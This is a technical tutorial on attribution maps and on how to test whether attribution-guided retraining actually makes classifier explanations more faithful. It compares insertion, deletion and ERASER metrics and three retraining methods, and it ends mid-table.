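# How to test whether attribution-guided retraining makes model explanations faithful

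## Attribution maps, retraining and the claim to be tested

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, gives each part of a neural network's input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. The parts are pixels or patches for an image classifier and words for a text classifier. For images, software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the picture. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to find out, for instance, whether a network that labels a brain scan "glioma" used the tumour or something else in the scan.

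Some researchers also retrain a network with a penalty computed from its attribution maps. They report that its explanations become more faithful, meaning that the maps match more closely what the network uses. This claim is hard to check because retraining changes the network and its maps at the same time.

### Ways of computing a map

A network gives an input $x$ with parts $x_1,\dots,x_d$ a score $f(x)$ for some class, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of part $i$. Dozens of methods compute $\phi$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts them by the mathematical choices behind them. Six of these methods are enough to follow the work on retraining.

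The input gradient requires the least computation of these methods. It measures $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. It can miss evidence that raised the score if the score has since levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034.

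Integrated gradients repair this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then add up to exactly $f(x)-f(x')$.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer in a convolutional network. Each map is a coarse grid that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The result is blurry. For the common ResNet-50 network, it is a 7 × 7 grid stretched to the size of the image, as Fel (2024) notes in *Sparks of Explainability*.

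The other three methods need no gradients. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. LIME hides many random combinations of patches, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the linear model's coefficients as the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output when part $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. In practice, SHAP estimates that average from a sample.

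These methods often disagree, and they can do so without any of them being wrong. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit if the baseline is $(0,0)$, but gives all of it to $x_2$ if the baseline is $(1,0)$. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim about faithfulness is therefore about a network together with one attribution method. In retraining, it helps to distinguish the guided attribution method, which is part of the training loss, from any held-out attribution method, which the training never used and which can therefore be used to check the result.

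### The training loss and its targets

Attribution-guided retraining usually minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the penalty for wrong answers, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ is large when the attribution map is far from a target, or when the network responds wrongly to an input masked using the map. The number $\lambda$ sets how much task performance can be traded for a better map. Each training step computes the prediction, the map and both penalties, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Because the map is a function of the weights, the adjustment acts on it directly. This requires second derivatives with Grad-CAM, which already contains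 gradients.

Targets for the attribution maps come from people or from the network itself. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had experts mark parts of the input that should not matter, and the loss penalised input gradients there. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses the network's own maps. Its loss penalises mismatch between the Grad-CAM map of a transformed brain scan and the transformed map of the original scan. They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and did not use the radiologists' tumour outlines in training.

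Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, also start from the network's own maps, but they reward maps that score well on a faithfulness metric instead of fixing a region in advance. For language models, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes targets built from the input word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. The paper calls these targets "pseudo-faithful" because there is no available set of explanations known to be faithful.

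The choice of target affects what a success would mean, because a human target adds outside knowledge that a network's own map cannot provide about which evidence should count. If the network depends on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, an accurate map of that network marks the shortcut, and training towards the map may strengthen the network's dependence on it.

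### Faithful, plausible, well placed

Reliance is how much the network's output depends on a given part of the input, and it is measured by changing that part and observing the output. Faithfulness is the agreement between an attribution map and the network's actual reliance. Plausibility is the agreement between the map and what people consider the right evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction standard for text. Its definition of faithfulness is wider, covering the model's whole "reasoning process", but reliance is the part that a heat map can express. Localisation is a measure related to plausibility and used for images. It is how far the map overlaps a region that somebody has outlined, such as a tumour or a bounding box.

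An attribution map can be faithful but implausible, or plausible but unfaithful. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the examples of a network that detects cows by the grass around them and one that recognises cars by the road. A map that highlights the grass is faithful, because the network uses the grass to detect cows. It is also implausible, and it fails any localisation test, because the annotated box surrounds the cow. A map of the same network that highlights the cow would pass the test but mislead its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

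Human judgement therefore cannot settle whether a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any map simplifies the network and must be wrong somewhere. It therefore makes sense to claim that maps are more faithful after retraining, but testing the claim requires a way to measure faithfulness.

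A map's tidiness, like its placement, is a poor guide to its faithfulness. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 test images and one network. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and closely fitted the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and slightly beyond. The Grad-CAM maps scored as more faithful on all four measures. When the researchers kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked, the network's confidence fell by 97.40% on average. Part of that fall may reflect how little of the picture was left, but Grad-CAM also scored better on two measures that depend on the ranking of pixels rather than the size of a region.

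The brain-scan experiment by Akter and colleagues shows the same gap after retraining. The share of scans whose highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour outline rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of the map's total weight inside the outline rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three faithfulness measures taken on the same networks, one improved, one got worse and one stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so the maps may have moved onto the tumour while the network kept using something else.

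### Insertion and deletion scores

The two measures on which Grad-CAM won are the insertion score and the deletion score, which Petsiuk and colleagues put forward as a way of taking human opinion out of the evaluation. Both use the map only as a ranking. The insertion score starts from a blank input, restores the parts in order from the highest-ranked down, and averages the network's confidence along the way. The deletion score starts from the full input and blanks the parts in the same order. Let $x^{\text{keep}}_s$ be the input with only its $s$ highest-ranked parts visible, and $x^{\text{drop}}_s$ the input with those $s$ parts blanked. In the form that Yoshikawa and Iwata use, with $f(\cdot)_y$ for the network's confidence in class $y$ and $S$ for the number of steps,

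$$\text{Ins}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f\big(x^{\text{keep}}_s\big)_y ,\qquad \text{Del}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f\big(x^{\text{drop}}_s\big)_y .$$

The insertion and deletion scores both lie between 0 and 1. A high insertion score and a low deletion score count as evidence of faithfulness because they indicate that the top-ranked parts are enough to produce the prediction and that the prediction collapses without them.

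Take an invented picture of a cow in a meadow, cut into four regions. Suppose the network's confidence in "cow" is 0.05 on a blank image, and that showing the grass adds 0.45, the cow 0.30, the fence 0.05 and the sky 0.05. The full picture then gets 0.90. Four rankings give these scores:

| Ranking | Confidence as regions are added | Insertion | Confidence as regions are removed | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
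| grass, cow, fence, sky | 0.50, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.763 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.188 |
| cow, grass, fence, sky | 0.35, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.225 |
| sky, fence, cow, grass | 0.10, 0.15, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.550 |
| average over all 24 orders | 0.26, 0.48, 0.69, 0.90 | 0.581 | 0.69, 0.48, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.369 |

The faithful map, which ranks grass highest, scores slightly better than the plausible one on both measures. The last row is the random-order baseline, the score this network gets when the ranking carries no information. An insertion score of 0.581 is not evidence of an informative ranking here, though it might look respectable on its own.

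Real networks are more complicated than this example, in which each region contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence assumption behind most tests of heat maps, and it fails whenever two parts matter only in combination. Scores also depend on the choice of blank. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they started insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. Some studies also stop before covering the whole image. Yoshikawa and Iwata average over only the top 30% or 50% of pixels, so their scores are not comparable with scores taken over the whole image.

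### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a matching pair of scores. Let $r$ be the set of words that the map marks as important and $x\setminus r$ the text without them. For the class $y$ that the network predicts,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)_y-f(x\setminus r)_y ,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)_y-f(r)_y .$$

Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the marked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the marked words are kept, so lower is better. In the meadow picture, with the grass as the only marked region, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both, so comparing results requires checking which version each paper used.

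DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that it doesn't depend on a single cut-off. They also report the same scores for words ranked at random, averaged over ten runs. In their results for a film-review classifier, the more plausible explanations scored lower on faithfulness. Attention weights, which the network computes to combine information from different words, agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, with agreement scores of 0.417 and 0.280. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random ranking.

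### The claim and its rivals

Call the network $f_0$ before retraining and $f_1$ after it. The claim under test is that maps of $f_1$ match what $f_1$ relies on better than maps of $f_0$ matched what $f_0$ relied on. Many reports also imply a stronger claim, that $f_1$ depends more on the marked evidence and less on everything else than $f_0$ did. The usual support is a rise in localisation, a tidier map, or better insertion and deletion scores. At least four other things can produce the same results, and more than one can occur in the same experiment.

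Retraining may change the attribution map without changing how the network makes its decision. Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any attribution map with a negligible effect on the prediction. Retraining is not intended to deceive, but its explanation loss rewards a better map however the optimiser produces it. If the new map happens to match the network's unchanged reliance on its inputs more closely, faithfulness has improved, but this does not show that the network has come to depend more on the marked evidence.

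The network may have become robust to masking. Many retraining methods use partly blanked inputs, and a network trained on those keeps its prediction whichever parts are missing. Suppose the cow classifier now reaches 0.85 as soon as any one region is visible, and 0.90 on the full picture. Its insertion score is then 0.863 for every possible ranking, including a random one, and this is higher than the best ranking scored before retraining. The deletion score worsens to 0.650. Akter and colleagues found the same pattern in their brain scans, with insertion up from 0.73 to 0.78 and deletion up from 0.36 to 0.41. They did not report random-order scores, so their figures cannot confirm that masking robustness was the cause.

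Improvements after attribution-guided retraining might come from the extra training alone. Yoshikawa and Iwata retrained an image classifier with their explanation loss and checked 1,000 test images individually. Both scores improved on 57.8% of them. Both also improved on 34.6% after plain fine-tuning, which is further training on the task without an explanation loss. The explanation loss can therefore be credited with at most the difference, about 23 percentage points. Without this comparison, it would have seemed responsible for the whole 57.8%. Maps can also become tidier without an attribution target. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms earlier findings that maps become sparser after adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when the input is changed slightly to mislead it.

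Finally, the metric may have been the training objective. Yoshikawa and Iwata's loss contains smoothed versions of the insertion and deletion scores, and they also used the two scores to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Good scores on new pictures then show that the optimisation generalised, but they are weak evidence of what the scores were meant to measure. Yoshikawa and Iwata recognised this problem and added sensitivity-n, a measure they had not optimised, which hides random patches and tests whether the drop in confidence follows the sum of the patches' attributions. Sensitivity-n improved too, but it also runs the network on masked pictures, so the improvement does not rule out an effect of masking.

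Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that explanation scores can be raised sharply without changing the explanations. They wrapped a text classifier in a second model that detects whether an input is an ordinary text, only the marked words, or the text with the marked words removed. Ordinary texts went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations for them did not change. For the other two kinds, the wrapper returned whatever confidence would give the best score. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention maps rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best genuine method, reached without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper deliberately, so their experiment is not evidence that ordinary retraining produces the same behaviour.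 But a loss that rewards high confidence on the marked parts and low confidence on the rest pushes a network towards it.

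## How a network is retrained on its own attributions

How far a loss pushes a network in that direction depends on what it rewards. Three methods retrain a classifier on its own attribution maps without human annotation. Saliency guided training (2021) trains the network to give the same answer when the parts of the input with the lowest attributions are removed. ID-ExpO (2024) includes the insertion and deletion scores in the loss. A 2026 method searches each image for the regions that support the prediction and trains the network to select the same regions after the image is flipped or rotated.

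### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, took the input gradient as the guided attribution method. Gradient maps often look speckled, because the gradient at an unimportant pixel can swing sharply when the picture changes slightly. If the gradient were a faithful map, they argued, features that do not matter would have gradients near zero. Their training procedure aims to make that true. For each batch of training examples, it has four steps:

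1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature, and sort the features by it.
2. Overwrite the $k$ features with the lowest gradients to make a masked copy $\tilde x$.
3. Run the network on both $x$ and $\tilde x$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} .$$

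Here $f(x)$ is the whole list of class probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they become more different. If the full input gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.01 for a masked copy that gives 0.85 and 0.15, and 0.23 for one that gives 0.6 and 0.4.

Training uses the map only to choose which features to hide. The loss has no term for the map itself, so the maps change only indirectly, as the output becomes less sensitive to the features that training keeps overwriting.

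Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in every experiment. They hid 50% of the pixels in images, replacing them with random colour values, and 60% to 80% of the words in texts. They tried five ways of hiding a word and kept the one with the best results, which was to replace it with the preceding high-ranked word. Accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but each pass through the data took three times as long.

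Their removal test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. They blacked out pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured accuracy as they went. A smaller area under the accuracy curve is better, because it means accuracy fell faster. The area was 3,360.4 for ordinary training, 2,258.8 for an ordinary network fine-tuned with the new loss, and 1,817.6 for saliency guided training. Accuracy also fell faster than with ordinary training when the ranking came from other gradient-based methods, which the training had not used. The researchers used only MNIST for this test because a blacked-out pixel looks like a digit's normal background, whereas blanking part of a photograph gives the network an image unlike those in its training data.

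Robustness to masking cannot explain this result, since it would have slowed the fall in accuracy. Fragility could be the cause, because a network that loses accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed would also produce a smaller area. The reported results don't include each network's area when pixels are removed in random order, so they don't rule this out.

For text, Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, on three datasets from the ERASER benchmark. FEVER involves checking claims against a source text, and e-SNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scores for gradient maps were:

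| Dataset | Score | Ordinary training | Saliency guided | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews | sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| FEVER | sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
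| e-SNLI | sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The gains are clearest on film reviews, where they also appeared with two attribution methods not used in retraining. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.265 to 0.306 with integrated gradients, and from 0.198 to 0.256 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On e-SNLI and FEVER, random words preserved the prediction better than the top-ranked words did, both before and after retraining and with all three attribution methods. Texts in e-SNLI average 16 words, so keeping the top 10% leaves only one or two, and Ismail and colleagues suspect that such extreme shortening itself disturbs the network.

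The table has only one random-removal value for two networks. Without a value for each, a reader cannot tell whether retraining improved the ranking of words or changed how the network reacts to any missing words. If the value for the retrained film-review network were 0.096 instead of 0.056, the difference would cancel the whole 0.040 gain in comprehensiveness.

The time-series experiments do have a random baseline for each network, and their results are mixed. They used ten synthetic datasets in which the informative positions have a constant added for one class and subtracted for the other. Ismail and colleagues combined four architectures with six attribution methods and measured how well each map identified those positions, relative to random ranking. Averaged over the datasets, precision improved in 16 of the 24 combinations and recall in 18. With integrated gradients, a temporal convolutional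 network's precision rose from 0.233 to 0.291 above random. The plain LSTM's precision stayed below random with every attribution method.

For the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, precision fell with five of the six methods and recall fell with four. The researchers' own averages do not support their claim that recall improved for Transformers. They hid between 2% and 90% of features, depending on the dataset and architecture, so a user would have to tune this share for each new problem.

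Two related methods also train on inputs masked with the network's own maps. *EDDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used Grad-CAM maps. For each image the network classified correctly, it made one copy without the low-scoring regions and another without the high-scoring regions. It added any copy that the network still classified correctly to the training batch under the original label. Training on copies without the high-scoring regions teaches the network to recognise an object from regions that its map ranked as unimportant. Insertion scores mostly rose, but deletion scores mostly got worse. Li and colleagues attributed the decline in deletion performance to training on masked images.

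Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, made robustness to masking the goal. They argue that attribution maps are often unfaithful because networks react when irrelevant regions turn blank. Their method, distractor erasure tuning, alternates between two steps. With the network fixed, it looks for the smallest mask on each training image that leaves the output nearly unchanged when a uniform colour covers everything else. With the masks fixed, it then retrains the network to reduce

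$$\|f_1(x)-f_1(x_m)\|_1+\lambda\,\|f_0(x)-f_1(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $x_m$ is the masked image. The first term makes the retrained network $f_1$ ignore what the mask hides, and the second keeps its outputs close to those of the original network $f_0$. On three image datasets, $f_1$ gave the same prediction as $f_0$ for at least 99.5% of images.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as accurate "by design" under tests that blank out pixels. That is fair, but it means such tests are not an independent check of the method. They therefore also compared their masks with planted evidence. On chest X-rays with a planted patch of noise, the overlap between mask and patch was 0.821, against 0.528 for the best gradient-based method.

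### Insertion and deletion scores as the loss

In 2024, Yoshikawa and Iwata published a method at the AISTATS conference that, unlike saliency guided training, includes a measure of faithfulness in its loss. The method, ID-ExpO (insertion/deletion metric-aware explanation-based optimization), fine-tunes a trained network to raise the insertion score of its maps and lower their deletion score.

The difficulty is that both scores depend on a ranking. A small change in the attribution scores usually leaves the ranking as it was, and at certain points it abruptly swaps two parts. A function that is flat between sudden jumps gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Yoshikawa and Iwata solved this by fading parts in and out. When the $s$ highest-ranked parts should be visible, part $i$ gets the visibility

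$$r_s(\phi_i)=\sigma\big(T(\phi_i-t_s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold $t_s$ lies midway between the scores ranked $s$ and $s+1$, and $T$ controls how sharp the transition is. For insertion, the faded input is $r_s(\phi_i)\,x_i+(1-r_s(\phi_i))\,b_i$, a blend of the original part $x_i$ and a background value $b_i$. For deletion, $x_i$ and $b_i$ change places.

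If four regions have attribution scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Yoshikawa and Iwata's rule sets $T$ to 1. At $s=2$, an ordinary insertion mask shows the first two regions completely and hides the other two. The soft mask shows all four, at 82%, 62%, 38% and 18%. If the second region's score rises slightly, that region becomes slightly more visible, so the loss has a usable gradient.

Written with these faded inputs, the loss is

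$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\frac{\lambda_1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f\big(x^{\text{keep}}_s\big)_y+\frac{\lambda_2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{f\big(x^{\text{drop}}_s\big)_y}{f(x)_y}+\lambda_3\|\phi\|_2^2 .$$

The second term falls as the network becomes more confident with the top-ranked parts visible. The third term falls as the network's confidence without those parts drops relative to its confidence on the full input. The last term stops the attribution scores from growing without limit.

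An update can reduce this loss by changing the map so that the parts that matter most come first, or by leaving the ranking alone and changing how the network responds to faded images. Yoshikawa and Iwata recognise that their loss works partly as training on masked images. They see this as an advantage because they think it reduces missingness bias, the distortion caused by masked images looking unlike anything in ordinary training data.

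The network has to recompute its maps throughout training, which takes a lot of computing power. LIME runs the network on 200 masked copies of an image to make each map, so one weight update on a batch of 128 images requires 25,600 runs. Grad-CAM needs far fewer runs.

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs. In the Grad-CAM result on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, both scores improved on 57.8% of test images with ID-ExpO and on 34.6% with plain fine-tuning. Both scores got worse on 6.9% of images with ID-ExpO and on 11.1% with plain fine-tuning.

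The appendix also describes what is effectively a random-mask run. One of the comparison losses, which Yoshikawa and Iwata adapted from earlier work on stable explanations, penalises any change in the prediction when random patches are removed, without using an attribution map. With that loss, both scores improved on 41.9% of images, which reduces ID-ExpO's lead from about 23 percentage points to about 16.

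ID-ExpO had no advantage over the other methods with Grad-CAM on STL-10. When the loss covered only the top 30% of pixels, ID-ExpO's accuracy on the image datasets fell below that of the other methods, and Yoshikawa and Iwata concluded that the penalty was too strong. When it covered the top 50%, accuracy was comparable or slightly lower, as long as they gave accuracy enough weight when choosing settings.

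The best support for the method comes from sensitivity-n, a measure that the loss does not include. When four patches were hidden at a time, ID-ExpO improved sensitivity-n on both image datasets, but the random-mask loss did not.

### Targets from a search

The newest of the three methods comes from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). Earlier work aligned Grad-CAM maps from before and after an image was flipped or rotated. The paper argues that two such maps can agree while the network uses different evidence for the two images, so it takes its targets from a search that measures the network's output directly.

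The search cuts an image into 16 regions and starts from a black picture. At each step it adds the region that gives the highest value of

$$\Psi(A)=f(x_A)_{\hat y}+c(x_A)+\big(1-f(x_{\setminus A})_{\hat y}\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of regions chosen so far, $x_A$ shows only those regions, $x_{\setminus A}$ shows everything else, and $\hat y$ is the class that the network predicts for the full image. The first term is the network's confidence in that class when it sees only the chosen regions. The last term grows as confidence without them falls. The middle term, $c$, measures how certain the network is overall, whichever class it favours. The search stops once the chosen regions alone give a confidence of 0.7, and the ordered list of regions becomes the target.

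Jiao and colleagues use a target only if the network classified the image correctly and confidently and the chosen regions cover a small enough area. They then transform the image and the target together. Suppose the search on a picture of a dog picked the head first. In the flipped picture, the head should again score higher than any other region. If the head scores 1.5 and a patch of grass scores 1.6, the loss is positive and training adjusts the weights until the head leads by a set margin $\delta$. In general, let $q_i(r)$ be the value of $\Psi$ when region $r$ joins the first $i-1$ target regions of the transformed image. The ranking loss is the average of

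$$\max\big(0,\;q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^{*})+\delta\big)$$

over all steps $i$ and all competing regions $r$, where $r_i^{*}$ is the target region for that step. A second loss penalises the network if the full set of target regions does not bring its confidence on the transformed image up to 0.7. Both losses join the usual task loss. To limit the cost, Jiao and colleagues let the search consider only four candidate regions at a time, applied the two losses once in every 20 training steps and ran much of the computation in parallel. A pass through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then took 5.4 hours, against 2.6 hours for plain training.

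The main results come from ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images, on 100 of ImageNet's classes. The insertion score rose 52.1%, from 0.4496 to 0.6840, and the deletion score fell 62.2%, from 0.1363 to 0.0515. Accuracy fell 0.28 percentage points, from 93.60% to 93.32%. Both scores also improved for a larger network of the same family. Robustness to masking alone would have raised the deletion score, so it cannot explain both changes.

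The gains in accuracy on transformed images were small. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, average accuracy on shifted, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12. For ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, the average gain was 0.33 points, although accuracy on shifted and rotated images fell slightly. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.30 points. These results weakly support the idea that the networks now use the same evidence wherever it appears. The ranking loss also exposes the network to additional transformed images, which could improve accuracy on such images without changing the evidence it uses.

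Plain fine-tuning can account for part of the other accuracy gains. On the full ImageNet, the new method raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 81.44% to 82.58%, but plain fine-tuning alone raised it to 82.15%. The attribution results have no row for plain fine-tuning, so its share of the 52.1% gain in insertion is unknown.

Jiao and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they varied or removed parts of the loss, and the results make that gap more important. The insertion score was 0.7050 with the loss weight $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.6840 at 0.10 (the setting behind the main results) and 0.7063 at 1.00. The effect may reach its ceiling at a low weight, or something else in the fine-tuning may produce much of the gain. The row for $\lambda=0$ repeats the baseline's figures, and Jiao and colleagues do not state whether that network went through the same fine-tuning. Another ablation suggests that the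 ranking loss changes the network's behaviour, since accuracy on noisy images was 53.12% with it and 45.46% without it.

Jiao and colleagues also tried a held-out attribution method, Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients, and measured how well its maps matched the outlined objects. For ViT-B/16, one localisation score fell from 0.8664 to 0.8638 and the other rose from 0.7400 to 0.7497. The same two scores for the search's own regions rose much more, from 0.8244 to 0.8906 and from 0.5508 to 0.6829. For the larger network, Grad-ECLIP's scores rose clearly, though an older method that aligns gradient maps did slightly better. They call the transfer to Grad-ECLIP "partial" and report no insertion or deletion scores for it.

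One of those localisation scores, the pointing game, is also easy to satisfy in the form used for the search. An image counts as a success if the chosen regions overlap the object's box at all, which favours large regions. In the ablations, the version of the loss with the best pointing-game score (0.9220) selected 80.78% of the image on average. Other area figures should also be read with care, because the average reported for what appears to be the same retrained network is 31.04% in one table, 37.03% in another and 24.48% in a third.

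### How far the loss overlaps with the metric

A high score is weaker evidence when the training loss already rewarded it. The amount of overlap differs between the three methods, and so does the evidence that lies outside it:

| Method | What the loss rewards | Reported score closest to the loss | Reported evidence further from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency guided training | the same output without the lowest-ranked features | sufficiency | comprehensiveness; known positions in time series |
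| ID-ExpO | high insertion and low deletion scores | insertion and deletion | sensitivity-n |
| Jiao and colleagues | high $\Psi$ for the target regions | insertion and deletion along the search | Grad-ECLIP localisation; accuracy on transformed images |

In saliency guided training, the KL term compares the model's output on the full input with its output when only the higher-ranked features remain. Sufficiency makes almost the same comparison, so its fall on film reviews, from 0.042 to 0.013, is roughly what the training should produce if it works at all. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing the highest-ranked words, which the training never does. Its rise from 0.200 to 0.240 is therefore more informative, although the missing random baseline limits what can be concluded from it.

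ID-ExpO trains networks on a loss that is almost the same as the metric used to evaluate them. The metric averages the network's confidence on partly hidden images. The loss averages the logarithm of that confidence, uses soft masks instead of hard ones, and measures the deletion term relative to the confidence on the full input. Both stop at the same 30% or 50% of pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata also evaluate each network with the attribution method used in its own loss, and they chose its settings using the same two evaluation scores.

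Jiao and colleagues use the same search to select regions and to produce the evaluation curves. They run it from a black image to the full one, recording two terms of $\Psi$ at each step. The network's confidence with only the chosen regions visible gives the insertion curve, and its confidence without them gives the deletion curve. Each step picks the region that scores highest on a sum containing both of the quantities used in the metric. The ranking loss trains the network to give high values of the same sum to the target regions.

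Even this much overlap does not guarantee a good score. When Jiao and colleagues kept only the first term of $\Psi$, which traces the insertion curve, the insertion score was 0.2778, well below the baseline's 0.4496. Keeping the first two terms gave 0.2064. The large improvements appeared only in the two versions that combined the middle term with the last.

Other researchers optimise the same curves without retraining the classifier. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adjusts the map to improve the insertion curve of a frozen network, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains a system to produce maps that do well on both curves. When the classifier stays fixed, only a better ranking can raise the score, whereas retraining can also raise it by changing how the network responds to masked inputs. Even with a frozen network, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* also examines the hidden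 computation behind the score, because the curve measures only the output.

For the meadow picture, the best ranking was grass, cow, fence, sky, with an insertion score of 0.763 and a deletion score of 0.188. Suppose that retraining leaves this ranking unchanged but makes the network answer "cow" with confidence 0.90 whenever the grass is visible and 0.05 whenever a blank covers it. The insertion score rises to 0.90 and the deletion score falls to 0.05, the best values possible for a network whose confidence stays between those two figures. The random-order baselines remain at 0.581 and 0.369, so comparing the scores with them would not reveal the change.

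According to the blanking test, this network now relies entirely on the grass. It may also do so on ordinary photographs, or it may only have learned to react to the blank patch. A photograph of a cow on a road, with no blank patch, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The network's confidence should fall sharply if it depends on grass alone, but should stay close to its level before retraining if it has only learned a response to blanks.

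## How a map can change while the decision stays the same

In the meadow example, the ranking stayed the same while the network's response to blanks changed. Conversely, retraining can change a network's attribution map without changing its answer to any input. This is possible because of how classifiers turn scores into probabilities.

### Adding the same amount to every score

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c(x)$, also called a logit, for each class $c$. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

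$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}} .$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. But the gradient of each raw score changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the new gradient can point anywhere.

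Take a network with two inputs and two classes, A and B. The raw score of A is $2x_1+x_2$ and the raw score of B is always 0. Now subtract $2x_1$ from both. At $x=(1,1)$, with a missing input set to 0, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of A | $2x_1+x_2$ | $x_2$ |
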